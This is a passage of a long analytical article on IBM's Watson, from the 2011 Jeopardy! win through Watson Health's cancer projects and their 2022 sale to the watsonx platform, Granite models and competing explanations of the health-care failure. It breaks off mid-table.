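# IBM's move from Watson Health to watsonx and the legacy of the Watson name

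## Watson's rise, the sale of Watson Health and what IBM kept of the name

IBM has used the name Watson for a series of artificial intelligence products. The first was a question-answering system that beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. IBM then applied the name to business software, and in 2015 it set up a division called Watson Health to sell health data, analytics and AI. It sold most of that division in 2022. In May 2023 it used the name again for watsonx, a generative AI platform.

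### The quiz machine

The Watson project began in 2006, when David Ferrucci, a computer scientist at IBM, pitched a computer that could win at *Jeopardy!*. IBM had wanted a new contest between human and machine since its Deep Blue computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to the company's history page *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Ferrucci thought a quiz would advance natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with ordinary human language.

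*Building Watson*, a set of IBM slides (Boloker, 2011), contrasts Watson's method with that of a search engine. Someone using a search engine reduces a question to two or three keywords, gets back documents ranked by popularity, and reads them to find the answer. Watson took in the whole question, listed possible answers, analysed the evidence for each and computed a confidence score. According to Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021), hundreds of algorithms worked on every stage, and the result was a list of candidates weighted by how likely each was to be correct. Because a wrong response loses a contestant money, Watson buzzed in only when its best candidate scored high enough. It finished nearly $50,000 ahead of Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

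IBM was considering medical uses for Watson before the match. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), an overview of the system for an AI magazine, listed health care among the fields where question answering could support professionals, along with compliance, customer support and several others. The day after the win, IBM ran an advertisement announcing that it was already exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*, contrasts that advertisement with what Ferrucci was telling people inside the company. Ferrucci explained that Watson picked out word patterns and predicted correct answers for a trivia game, and that it might well fail a second-grade reading test. His view was much the same ten years later, when he told Axios that the machine "was making linguistic predictions" without any deep interpretation.

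Quiz clues have known answers, usually written down, so engineers can test a ranking of candidate answers on old clues and adjust it until the correct ones come out on top. This is harder to do in cancer care, where clear questions and agreed answers are scarce.

In a clinic, Watson had to interpret patients' records. Lynda Chin, who led one of IBM's first hospital projects, told the medical news site STAT in 2017 that her team had spent many hours on the acronyms, shorthand, mistakes and differing writing styles in doctors' notes. Scientific American republished STAT's investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Strickland (2019), in *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, that other AI systems of the period also could not handle ambiguity in medical documents and missed subtle clues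 that a human doctor would notice.

STAT's reporters watched three oncologists and five IBM engineers train Watson on bladder cancer. The software marks its top recommendation in green, alternatives in orange and treatments to avoid in red. The group discussed whether surgery to remove the bladder should be green for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said it seldom cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that no randomised trial existed to settle many of these choices. The doctors had to pick colours anyway, with no established answers to check them against.

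### Two cancer projects

Chin's project was the Oncology Expert Advisor, which IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced in October 2013. It was meant to advise doctors on treatment. *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the hospital had shelved the project in late 2016 and was looking at other contractors.

Auditors at the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, put the cost at more than $62.1 million. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consulting firm PwC, nearly all without the board's approval, according to the trade magazine CIO's report on the audit. IBM's contract was originally worth $2.4 million and grew through renewals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. The auditors also found that the hospital consistently set fees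 just below the threshold for board approval and had spent $11.59 million in donations it had not yet received, according to the medical equipment news site DOTmed.

All this is strong evidence about how MD Anderson bought things but much weaker evidence about the software, because the auditors were reviewing procurement. An IBM spokesperson called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have deployed it had it chosen to, but nobody could test that claim once the work had stopped. The system was still restricted to test cases when IBM ended its support in 2016, and a restart would have meant connecting it to a new medical records system that MD Anderson had since installed. Chin's account is more useful about the technical problems. Besides the trouble with records, Chin named a shortage of data as the "showstopper", because even 10,000 lung cancer patients are too few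 to show which subgroups respond to which drug, and Watson had no network of hospitals supplying more.

Watson for Oncology, a separate product that IBM built with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, did reach patients. By September 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson products, depending on how many they bought. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse typed in patients' details for about 90 minutes a week and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson".

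The investigation in Scientific American found that Watson's recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who entered the treatments they preferred. The software searched published studies only to find supporting material, and its training did not use outcomes, such as whether past patients had lived longer on one treatment than another. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias", founded on the hospital's great experience. Many users misunderstood where the recommendations came from. A doctor at Jupiter told patients that the system was like a worldwide consultation, and the head of a New Jersey hospital group believed that it drew on how doctors around the world treated a given cancer.

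That design limited what early studies of the product could prove. Most of them measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson and local doctors chose the same treatment. Concordance was about 33 percent in an unpublished Danish study, after which the hospital decided not to buy the product, and as high as 96 percent for some cancers elsewhere. A high figure means that local doctors practise much as Memorial Sloan Kettering does. It does not show that patients do better, and by 2017 IBM had run no clinical trials to test whether they did. The best case for the product came from a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time. A New York specialist's preferences were probably better for their patients than a generalist's judgment, but nobody had measured the benefit.

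The most damaging criticism came in July 2018 and concerned the training cases. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) drew on slides that Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented inside IBM the previous summer. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them largely to training on a small number of "synthetic" cases (invented patients) and the views of a few specialists for each cancer. According to the trade site Healthcare Dive, the slides also included a complaint from a doctor at Jupiter that the hospital could not use the product for most cases and had bought it partly for marketing.

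Memorial Sloan Kettering told Advisory Board (2018) that it had begun with data from real patients and that IBM later judged synthetic cases to be better training material. Standards of care change fast, so old records can teach outdated treatment, and an invented case can cover options that the hospital's own patients never received. These are reasonable grounds for using invented cases, but they do not answer the complaint that the cases were few and reflected few opinions. IBM called STAT's account inaccurate and out of date, and told Fortune (2018) that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. The 2018 reports agree that the bad advice had not killed anyone.

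### What IBM bought and what it sold

The cancer advisers were Watson's best-known medical products, but IBM spent most of the money elsewhere. Under Ginni Rometty, then its chief executive, IBM launched Watson Health in April 2015 and bought four companies over about the next year.

| Company | Business | Purchase completed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phytel | Software that finds patients who are missing needed care | Second quarter of 2015 | Not disclosed |
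| Explorys | Analysis of clinical data and costs of care | Second quarter of 2015 | Not disclosed |
| Merge Healthcare | Software for storing and handling medical images | October 2015 | $1,036 million |
| Truven Health Analytics | Data on the use, quality and cost of health care | April 2016 | $2.6 billion |

Truven was IBM's most prized acquisition, with more than 8,500 clients, including government agencies, employers, health plans and drug companies. IBM paid a high price for the business, which had earlier sold for $1.2 billion, according to Health Data Management's *IBM makes big bet on healthcare with Truven acquisition*. When the magazine asked the analyst John Moore whether IBM had overpaid, he said value was in the eye of the beholder.

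On 21 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell. The buyer was Francisco Partners, an investment firm that specialises in technology companies, and the joint announcement from Francisco Partners (2022) listed six groups of products:

- Health Insights, a set of analytics tools
- MarketScan, a research database of insurance claims
- Clinical Development, software for running drug trials
- Social Program Management, which governments use to administer benefits
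- Micromedex, a reference work on drugs
- imaging software

Watson for Oncology was not on the list. The deal closed in the United States and Canada on 30 June 2022 and in most other countries over the following six months. On 30 June, Francisco Partners named the new company Merative, with headquarters in Ann Arbor, Michigan.

The two sides did not disclose the price in January. Press reports at the time put it at more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). IBM disclosed the exact figure, $1,065 million in cash, a year later in the notes to its annual report for 2022.

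Commentators compared the sale price with the "more than $4 billion" that IBM had reportedly spent, which would mean it got back about a quarter. The $4 billion figure is roughly right, but it is unclear what it covers. Fortune (2016) gave it as the cost of the purchases, while an announcement of the Truven deal on the site HIT Consultant described it as investment "to acquire and build" IBM's health business, which could include more than purchase prices. IBM's annual report for 2015 provides better bounds. Merge and Truven together cost about $3.6 billion. Phytel and Explorys were among twelve acquisitions that cost $1,210 million in total, so the four health companies cost at most about $4.8 billion. On those figures, the sale brought in between 22 and 29 percent of the purchase prices.

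Even that range is not a like-for-like comparison, because the package IBM sold did not match the four companies. Social Program Management, for example, came from none of them. IBM had also collected six years of revenue from these businesses and paid six years of wages and development costs in a division that employed 7,000 people in 2017. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate how much Watson Health lost overall.

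IBM recorded a pre-tax gain of $258 million on the sale in its 2022 accounts, but it could still have made a large loss on what it originally paid for the assets. The gain is measured against their book value, which IBM had been writing down for years. For example, IBM had given Merge's technology, customer relationships and trademarks an average useful life of seven years, most of which had passed by 2022.

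### What stayed

IBM's priorities changed after Arvind Krishna became chief executive in April 2020. He set out to make the company smaller and more focused, the Gartner analyst Arun Chandrasekaran told CIO Dive. In November 2021 IBM separated off Kyndryl, the business that ran other companies' computer infrastructure. Krishna wanted to concentrate on AI and hybrid cloud, in which a company spreads its computing over its own machines and ones it rents. IBM gave the same reason for selling the health assets, and Tom Rosamilia, the head of its software business, called the deal a clear next step towards that strategy.

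Rosamilia added that "IBM remains committed to Watson, our broader AI business", and to its clients in health care technology, but did not name any products or a budget. The statement was accurate in one respect, because the deal did not include the core Watson AI technology, as Ridley pointed out. IBM sold databases, reference works and imaging tools, most of which it had acquired, and kept the Watson name and the AI software that carried it.

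By then the name no longer referred to any one system. Lohr described the Watson of July 2021 as "a collection of software tools" that companies used to build applications, mostly to automate basic tasks in areas such as accounting, payments and customer service. Watson Assistant was for building chatbots, Watson Discovery for searching a company's documents, Watson Studio for developing machine learning models and Watson Orchestrate for automating routine office work. IBM had already sold Watson Marketing, but it also kept adding products to the range. In prepared remarks on its first-quarter 2022 results, a few months after agreeing to the health sale, IBM (2022) told investors about Watson Orders, an automated order-taker that it was testing with McDonald's at drive-throughs.

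## What IBM promised when it launched watsonx

IBM announced watsonx on 9 May 2023 at its annual Think conference in Orlando, putting the Watson name back at the front of its marketing. Watsonx was a platform for companies to build, run and oversee AI applications. It relied on foundation models, large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT had made such models famous about six months earlier. Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, told reporters that watsonx came out of three years of investment, according to Tech Brew's *Before ChatGPT, there was IBM Watson* (2023). IBM would not tell CNBC what the platform had cost to build or how long the work had taken, according to *IBM takes another shot at Watson as A.I. boom picks up steam* (2023).

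None of the three watsonx products was on sale when IBM announced them. In its launch release, IBM (2023) described the products and said when it expected to finish them, but warned that its plans could change without notice and that readers should not use the information "in making a purchase decision". IBM did keep to the timetable.

| Product | Purpose | Planned date | Available from |
|---|---|---|---|
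| watsonx.ai | Studio for training, adapting and deploying models | July 2023 | 11 July 2023 |
| watsonx.data | Store for the data that models and analysts use | July 2023 | 11 July 2023 |
| watsonx.governance | Toolkit for monitoring and documenting models | Later in 2023 | 5 December 2023 |

The July date comes from *IBM watsonx is now available* (Yusuf, 2023), and the December date comes from ITPro's *IBM's watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI*.

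### How a bank might use it

Citi was one of the companies exploring watsonx in 2023. Marc Sabino, Citi's chief auditor for AI innovation, saw promise in "connecting your controls to your internal policies". A control is a check, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment, and each one should be based on a written policy. Software that connected the two would read a control and find the policy behind it.

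The work starts in watsonx.data. The bank's policies and audit reports sit in different systems, some on its own machines and some on rented cloud servers. Staff reach them all through a single point of entry, and the software controls who may see what. IBM calls the design a lakehouse because it combines the cheap storage of a data lake, which holds files of any kind, with the querying and controls of a data warehouse.

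In watsonx.ai, the bank's developers choose one of IBM's models or one of thousands from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. They can fit the model to the bank's documents inexpensively in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the policies for text relevant to each question and passes it to the model along with the question. In prompt tuning, which IBM scheduled for September 2023, developers supply examples of controls already matched to policies. Training on these examples adjusts a short string of numbers placed before every input and leaves the model itself unchanged. The bank deploys the result wherever it runs its other software.

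Its auditors then use watsonx.governance, which IBM (2023) compared to a "nutrition label" when it announced the release date in November. The toolkit documents the model and monitors it for bias and drift. Drift is a change in performance as the inputs become less like those the developers prepared for, which could happen if the bank rewrote its policies. The toolkit covers other companies' models as well as IBM's.

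A bank that began in July 2023 had to wait almost five months for this last step. In his post announcing the July release, IBM executive Kareem Yusuf wrote that AI governance "should never be an afterthought".

The first Watson took much more work to customise. In McKinsey Quarterly's *You've got to be willing to "do," as opposed to getting disrupted*, Krishna described the AI of that era as "fragile and somewhat bespoke". People labelled a lot of data and built a model for one task, then had to start again if the task or some of the data changed. IBM's Bill Lobig made the same point in Fierce Network's *IBM adds an 'x' to Watson*, and said the expense had led businesses to automate only high-value tasks with plentiful data. Fortune (2023) called the original system's running costs "prohibitive".

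Foundation models remove much of that labelling, but the bank still needs people who know its policies to check whether the matches are right. This is feasible because someone at the bank wrote the policies and can interpret them. Checking answers was much harder with Watson for Oncology's bladder cancer cases.

### The choice of name

The original Watson took its name from Thomas J. Watson Sr., IBM's first chief executive. In 2023 IBM planned to use two versions of the name. TechSpot reported that "Watson" was for tools aimed at individual users, such as Watson Assistant and Watson Code Assistant, while "watsonx" was a separate line. But by October 2024 the coding tool was called watsonx Code Assistant, and IBM now also counts Orchestrate as part of watsonx.

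In its launch release, IBM did not explain the "x" in watsonx. The analyst firm RedMonk (2023), which has IBM as a client, acknowledged that the name was "somewhat controversial" but thought it worked. In its view, "Watson" reminded buyers that IBM had long worked in AI, and the "x" signalled something new.

IBM kept the Watson name but has mostly left health care out of its accounts of Watson's history. The introduction to its *Watson to watsonx* page runs from Deep Blue through *Jeopardy!* to the new platform. In describing how clients used Watson, the page names financial services and retail as the industries. IBM's page about the quiz victory covers Watson's later use in banking, weather forecasting and monitoring water use in California, but doesn't mention Watson Health. The AI Summit's *IBM's decade of AI* (2025), a conference organiser's press release subtitled "From Watson to watsonx",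 starts its list of milestones in 2023 and mentions health care only as an industry in which IBM has clients. Krishna has discussed the health failure quite freely in interviews, so the omission looks like a marketing decision rather than company-wide silence.

### The claims and how to test them

IBM's executives made several claims in May 2023 that someone could check.

| Claim | Made by | What would test it |
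|---|---|---|
| AI has become "100 times cheaper" | Krishna | The full cost of the same set of tasks under the old and new methods |
| Answers are more accurate than rivals' | IBM, as paraphrased in the press | Error rates of both systems on the same business tasks |
| Clients keep full control of their data | Krishna | Contract terms, security audits and any record of leaks |
| AI can take over 30 to 50 percent of repetitive back-office tasks | Krishna | The share of such work automated by 2026 to 2028 |
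| watsonx.data cuts data warehouse costs by up to 50 percent | IBM's launch release | Customers' bills before and after switching |

IBM gave a basis only for the last claim. It explained in a footnote that it had compared its list prices with those of several large cloud data warehouses, and that savings might vary. Big customers usually negotiate discounts, so list prices are a weak guide to what they pay, but a buyer could at least repeat the comparison.

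Krishna made the "100 times cheaper" remark to Reuters, whose report TechCentral republished. He did not give a price or say what had become cheaper. He probably meant what he said next, that creating the first model is expensive but a non-expert can easily adapt it to "a hundred or a thousand different tasks". He had made the same argument to Waters earlier that year in *Arvind Krishna*, a Financial Times interview.

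On this reading, the saving depends on how many tasks share a model. If a custom model used to cost B for each task, and the new method costs F once for the foundation model plus A for each adaptation, then the new method averages F/N + A per task over N tasks. If an adaptation costs a twentieth of an old custom model, the saving cannot exceed twentyfold, however many tasks there are. To save a hundredfold, A has to be below a hundredth of B, and enough users have to share the foundation model to make F/N tiny as well. That is plausible for a client that rents a model someone else has trained, but the client also pays each time the model runs, and Krishna's remark does not cover that cost.

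The accuracy claim is harder to assess because IBM published no comparison at the launch. According to Axios' *IBM's generative AI strike force*, IBM said that watsonx gave more accurate answers than rivals. The nearest thing to evidence in that report is a remark by Dario Gil, IBM's head of research, that systems like ChatGPT were "not ready for primetime" because of "all sorts of random and made-up facts". This was a fair criticism of ChatGPT in 2023, but IBM's language models also work by predicting the next word and can make things up too. Looking up answers in a company's documents reduces the problem for any model, including competitors' models.

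Krishna's promise about data did the most to distinguish watsonx from public chatbots. He told Fortune that clients could train and deploy AI "all while retaining full control of their data". IBM's *Building AI for business*, from September 2023, explained that clients own their data, IBM does not train its models on it, and clients can take the models they build elsewhere. A customer's lawyers can check all of these terms in a contract. Krishna went further in a session with reporters, saying that companies could deploy their adapted models "without any danger of their code leaking", which no supplier can guarantee.

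Krishna was more cautious about explanation. He told Axios that anyone who calls a large AI model explainable "is not being completely truthful", because nobody can set out its reasoning and logic. He said a supplier can disclose the data that went into a model, and outsiders can measure whether its answers are biased by gender, age or postcode. But IBM promised documentation for "transparent and explainable outcomes" in the launch release, and it still advertises "explainable AI workflows" on its watsonx page. These claims are compatible with Krishna's view if "explainable" refers to the process around the model. The bank's auditors could find out which version of the model matched a control to a policy and how often such matches had been wrong, but not why the model chose that policy.

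### Granite and the case for small models

The first test of IBM's claims about its own models came in September 2023, when it released Granite, a family of foundation models it had trained itself. The first two each had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. IBM said each model fitted on a single graphics chip with 32 gigabytes of memory, which is correct, since 13 billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. IBM trained them on about a trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from the internet, academic writing, code, law and finance, and listed no separate medical collection.

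IBM also filtered the training text for hateful and profane content and aimed to keep an auditable link from each model to the exact version of every dataset used to train it. When the models went on general release on 28 September, IBM offered clients its standard contractual protection against intellectual property claims (IBM, 2023). The protection applied to models IBM had developed, so clients who chose Meta's Llama 2, which IBM also offered, could not rely on it.

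In that announcement, IBM said its internal benchmarks showed that specialised models can be more accurate and need less infrastructure, but it gave no scores. It made a more modest claim a year later when it announced Granite 3.0, which included models of 2 and 8 billion parameters under a permissive open licence. IBM (2024) said these matched or beat "similar-sized" models. That comparison helps someone choose among small models, but not between a small model and a large one.

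Krishna discussed that choice in a February 2025 TIME interview with Perrigo, *How IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Is Thinking About AI and Quantum Computing*. He said that IBM had considered in 2020 whether to put all its investment into one very large model and had decided against it because running costs grow with "the square of the size of the model". A model with 1 trillion parameters would therefore cost 10,000 times as much to run as one with 10 billion, and few businesses would pay that for an answer that was 1 percent better.

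By the standard estimate, producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so the work of running a model grows in proportion to its size, not the square of its size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If developers increase the amount of text in proportion to the model, for instance by using 20 tokens per parameter, the total training work grows with the square of the model's size.

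| | 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to produce one token | 20 billion | 2 trillion | 100 |
| Memory for parameters, at two bytes each | 20 gigabytes | 2 terabytes | 100 |
| Training text, at 20 tokens per parameter | 200 billion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 100 |
| Operations to train the model | 1.2 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10,000 |

Krishna's figure of 10,000 is about right for training but about a hundred times too high for running. Even 100 can be too high, because many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token does about five times as much computation as a 10-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters. IBM used the same design for some Granite 3.0 models to make them cheaper to run.

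Arithmetic is only part of the cost of running a model, and some of the other costs support Krishna's argument. The trillion-parameter model in the table needs at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its parameters, while the small one fits on a single chip. A bank that insists on its own hardware and asks the large model only a few questions an hour would pay for 25 mostly idle chips. A cloud provider avoids this by sharing the chips among thousands of customers.

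The size of the error matters for the business decision. If a small model answers a question for a hundredth of a cent, a large one is right one percentage point more often, and each mistake costs the bank $5 to fix, the large model saves an average of 5 cents per question in corrections. It is clearly worth buying at 100 times the small model's price, or 1 cent per question, but not at 10,000 times, or $1. Small models are still the better choice where mistakes cost little or the accuracy gap is close to zero, which probably covers a lot of routine sorting and summarising.

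Krishna also argued that small models can be more accurate, a claim IBM repeated in *The boldest ideas from the Think stage*. When Perrigo objected that general models had tended to beat specialised ones, Krishna gave the example of a blast furnace, whose controls have to be right every time and need a model with some grasp of time-series analysis. This is a good argument for using specialised models for forecasting, but it is little evidence that small models are more accurate at reading contracts or answering customers, the language tasks for which IBM was selling Granite. Krishna also expected small models to "leverage the big ones for teaching", so someone would still have to train the large ones.

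IBM's strategy was less settled at the time than this account suggests. In July 2023, Yusuf said that one of IBM's aims for the following year was to use models with more than 100 billion parameters.

### What IBM offers now

By June 2026 Krishna had changed the cost figure, saying in Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI* that smaller models are "effectively one-hundredth of the cost to run". He did not give model sizes this time, but the ratio matches the standard estimate for his earlier example. He also conceded that there was "very little demand" for small models or for running models on a company's own premises. He expected customers to change their minds within 24 months as the price of large models rose.

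In the same interview Krishna said that "we are not a foundation model provider". IBM does train its own Granite models, but the interviewer had just asked how it compared with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Krishna most likely meant that IBM does not compete with them to sell access to the most capable models. He predicted that foundation models would become commodities, with very little cost to switch between them, and that IBM would help clients use each of them economically and safely. In 2023 watsonx already offered other companies' models, but IBM was also promoting its own as the product of years of heavy investment.

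The place of watsonx in the company's pitch has shrunk as well. When Krishna presented third-quarter results in October 2026, he described four platforms, according to Kovar (2026), in *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off*:

- Confluent, for up-to-the-minute business data
- watsonx, for developing software and coordinating AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of several steps
- HashiCorp and Apptio, for identity, policy, costs and performance
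- Red Hat, for running everything across clouds and a company's own machines

The watsonx entry includes Orchestrate, which coordinates the agents, and a coding tool called Bob. IBM still sells watsonx.data and watsonx.governance, but in this pitch, products from companies it has bought handle much of the data and oversight work. Krishna also announced that Bob can now run on a customer's own premises, so regulated businesses can keep their code and models on their own infrastructure. For those customers, this supports the 2023 promise about code leaks better than any assurance from IBM.

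## How IBM and its critics explain the Watson Health failure

Krishna says Watson Health failed because IBM built the wrong kind of product for the wrong industry. Most critics say IBM advertised the product long before it had evidence that it worked. As a platform of separate tools for many industries, watsonx would fix much of the problem Krishna describes. But if the critics are right, buyers should worry about how IBM supports its claims, however it designs the software.

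### Krishna's account from 2022 to 2026

Krishna's predecessor, Ginni Rometty, admitted little. "We never overpromised," she told the Fortune columnist Lashinsky (2019), though "the world was mesmerized by this idea". She did accept that "you cannot just put AI on top of existing workflows", but as a lesson for the whole technology industry. She also preferred to call Watson a capability rather than a business, which made it harder to ask whether the business was doing well.

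Krishna first gave his explanation in a 2022 TIME interview, *IBM Was Once King of AI*, a few months after agreeing to sell the health assets. He said he was "completely unapologetic for what transpired over the last decade" and thought IBM deserved credit for taking AI out of the laboratory with Watson. He put part of the blame on customers, who he said were not quite ready to trust AI with critical decisions in 2012 to 2014. In his view, IBM's own error was to start with those decisions. Companies that started with book or film recommendations could make mistakes while people got used to the technology, because a slightly wrong recommendation hurts nobody. He said IBM would now take "more measured steps" and avoid moonshots.

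By February 2025 he was more critical of the company, telling Perrigo that IBM had begun building "monolithic" systems to attack a whole problem such as cancer, and that this was "the wrong approach". He said IBM was not known for medicine and did not understand how hospitals or their regulator worked. He did not fault the teams, but wished IBM had thought about all this "just for a couple of minutes at the beginning". On The Verge's podcast Decoder that December, he again called the effort too monolithic, and called health care "inappropriate".

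In June 2026 he gave Masters of Scale a numbered list, in front of an audience at IBM's Manhattan headquarters:

1. IBM built one large application for one industry when it should have made "building blocks".
2. It chose health care, perhaps the hardest field of all.
3. It knew nothing about the industry or the customer. "How many IBMers deal with the FDA? None," he said, referring to the US regulator of drugs and medical devices.

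Between 2022 and 2025, IBM's explanation changed from saying the market had not been ready to saying IBM itself had not been. Throughout, Krishna has held that health care was a bad place to start and that the mistake was strategic. When the Masters of Scale host asked whether the technology had been ready, Krishna said "There's always all those things" and returned to strategy. He has been more open about the old technology's weaknesses when explaining why foundation models are better, as he did to McKinsey Quarterly.

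In these TIME and Masters of Scale interviews, he does not discuss IBM's advertising or the lack of clinical trials. He came closest in 2022, when he said that once a technology leaves the lab, "your imagination begins to run away in terms of all it can do".

Some of his account does not fit the facts well. The claim that nobody at IBM dealt with the FDA can only be true of the early years. From 2015 IBM owned Merge, which made imaging software, a field the FDA regulates, and Watson Health grew to employ thousands of people. Even at the start, IBM was working with doctors at two of the best-known cancer hospitals in the United States and could have asked them how hospitals work.

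IMD's *Why ChatGPT won’t crash and burn like IBM Watson* (2023), an article from a Swiss business school, describes advice that Martin Kohn, who had worked for IBM Research, recalled giving the company. He recommended using Watson only for jobs it would certainly do well, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a drug, and expanding in small steps from there. By his account, executives who wanted something bigger ignored him. This is one man's recollection, but it resembles what Ferrucci was telling colleagues at the time about Watson's limits. If both are right, people at IBM saw the risk at the time, and the company chose the more ambitious plan anyway.

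The difficulty of medicine, Krishna's second point, cannot be the whole explanation, because Watson also struggled in education, which involves no life-and-death decisions or FDA oversight. IBM tried to make Watson a tutor, but according to a 2024 article in LA School Report, it could not motivate children or even keep them focused on the material. Satya Nitta, who spent five years on the project, concluded that AI is "not great as a replacement for humans". Krishna's other two points fit the tutor better, because it was a finished product for an industry in which IBM was not an expert.

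His explanation is also convenient, because watsonx avoids each mistake on his list. It is a set of building blocks that IBM sells across industries, and many of the buyers are banks and other large companies that IBM has served for decades. The list may still be right, but it is worth comparing with accounts from people who have less at stake.

### How commentators use the failure

Most commentators use Watson Health as a warning about hype, and they began doing so well before the sale. STAT's 2017 investigation, as Scientific American summarised it, found Watson for Oncology "falling short of the lofty expectations IBM created for it". The medical blog Science-Based Medicine then contrasted STAT's findings with years of hopeful headlines, such as one saying the future of health care "could be elementary with Watson". In 2021 Lohr contrasted IBM's advertising with Ferrucci's private caution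 in The New York Times. When the sale came, Slate's January 2022 podcast episode *The Downfall of One of the World's Biggest Brains* recalled a "monumental advertising and PR campaign" that had promised to transform health care.

Some of these verdicts rely on the same reporting. Casey Ross, the guest on Slate's podcast, was one of the two reporters behind STAT's 2017 investigation, which was also the source for the Science-Based Medicine post. Lohr did separate reporting. The hype explanation therefore depends on perhaps two substantial bodies of reporting. Both are good, and STAT's included internal IBM slides, but the many articles that repeat them add little evidence.

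*IBM Sells Watson Health* (2022), by the technology analyst firm Current Analysis, is closer to Krishna's view. It says that IBM and MD Anderson both "vastly underestimated the challenges of the project". It also says that IBM spent more than $5 billion on companies to help train Watson, which exceeds the maximum of $4.8 billion that IBM's accounts allow for the four main health purchases.

When watsonx arrived, several journalists applied the same warning to it. Tech Brew placed the platform in "another AI hype wave". In Fortune's *IBM brings back Watson as AI heats up*, Morris (2023) observed that IBM had once made many of the boasts AI companies were now making, particularly about learning from human language. Axios, whose writer disclosed having a spouse at IBM, wrote that the company "knows about failed AI hype" and that its revenue had declined for ten consecutive years after *Jeopardy!*.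 But the revenue figure is poor evidence, because IBM's revenue rose slightly in 2018 and much of the overall decline came from businesses unrelated to Watson, some of which IBM sold.

Others used Watson's story to predict ChatGPT's future. In *America Forgot About IBM Watson. Is ChatGPT Next?*, an Atlantic article published four days before the watsonx launch, Schwerin (2023) argued that Watson had won *Jeopardy!* and was then "sanded down into business tools", and that the same thing was happening again. This was half right, since developers have built language models into many business tools but the public has not forgotten ChatGPT.

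IMD had predicted the opposite two months earlier. It argued that Microsoft had put ChatGPT's technology into the Bing search engine, where odd or irrelevant answers did little harm, and had kept it away from hospitals. Krishna had drawn the same lesson in 2022 with his example of book recommendations. Starting with low-risk uses is a sensible way to introduce a technology, but it protects a company only while the technology stays in those uses, and by late 2026 hospitals were adopting generative AI too.

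Some writers were more favourable, and thought that IBM had learned from the failure, or at least that the name was still worth having. RedMonk approved of the watsonx name, but acknowledged in the same post that the perception of failure had been "difficult for IBM to shake". RedMonk, which has IBM as a client, was judging the marketing, so its approval is not evidence that the software is good.

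The analysts Baer and Adrian wrote in *IBM and Watson 2.0* in November 2023 that "few if any" first-generation Watsons had reached commercial production. This time, they said, IBM had chosen to focus on ease of use and what customers needed, and its research and software divisions were at last working to a common plan. They had just spent a day at IBM's research centre, where executives presented the strategy and a slide showing the logos of more than three dozen clients and partners. Their account is a good guide to what IBM said it had learned, but they had little opportunity to see whether customers agreed.

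Baer and Adrian's remark about production seems to conflict with IBM's account. Fierce Network's *Can IBM bring Watson back to life?* (2023) reports IBM's claims that 70 percent of global banks had used Watson and that the pharmacy chain CVS had used it to schedule Covid vaccinations when call volumes soared. The two accounts can both be true if IBM was counting later tools that carried the Watson name, while Baer and Adrian meant systems descended from the quiz machine. But Watson for Oncology did get into hospitals, and its trouble was that this happened before anyone had shown that it helped.

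*IBM Watson missed the AI revolution* (2023), by the research firm HFS, named a more concrete change. IBM seemed to have learned from the first launch by using watsonx internally before selling it. This would answer the complaint about hype, because a company that uses its own software finds out early what does not work. Krishna has since told Masters of Scale that for the first six months to a year, IBM was probably spending more on its internal AI projects than it saved.

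In September 2026 Oliver Kharraz, the chief executive of the doctor-booking service Zocdoc, used Watson Health to make a broader argument. Kharraz (2026), in *Zocdoc CEO*, a commentary for Fortune, listed it with three other failures:

- Haven, a joint venture of Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan Chase that lasted about three years
- Walmart's 51 clinics, which the company decided to close in 2024
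- Babylon Health, a British company that offered AI-powered primary care through an app and collapsed in 2023

Kharraz concluded that outsiders cannot disrupt health care and that companies have to fix it from within, by connecting to existing hospitals, insurers and records systems. His company, Zocdoc, makes its money this way. His list also includes only failures, so it cannot show that outsiders always fail. Watson Health is an odd example, because Kharraz defines disruption as building a separate system and forcing established institutions to adapt or disappear, while IBM sold software to hospitals and had a leading hospital train it. His point about fitting in with existing systems is stronger, and MD Anderson's change of records system supports it.

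### Which explanation fits the clinical record

The problems at the two cancer projects can be set against both explanations.

| What went wrong | Does Krishna's account explain it? | Would a modular platform prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Watson struggled with doctors' notes | Yes, medicine is a hard field | No, though better language models help |
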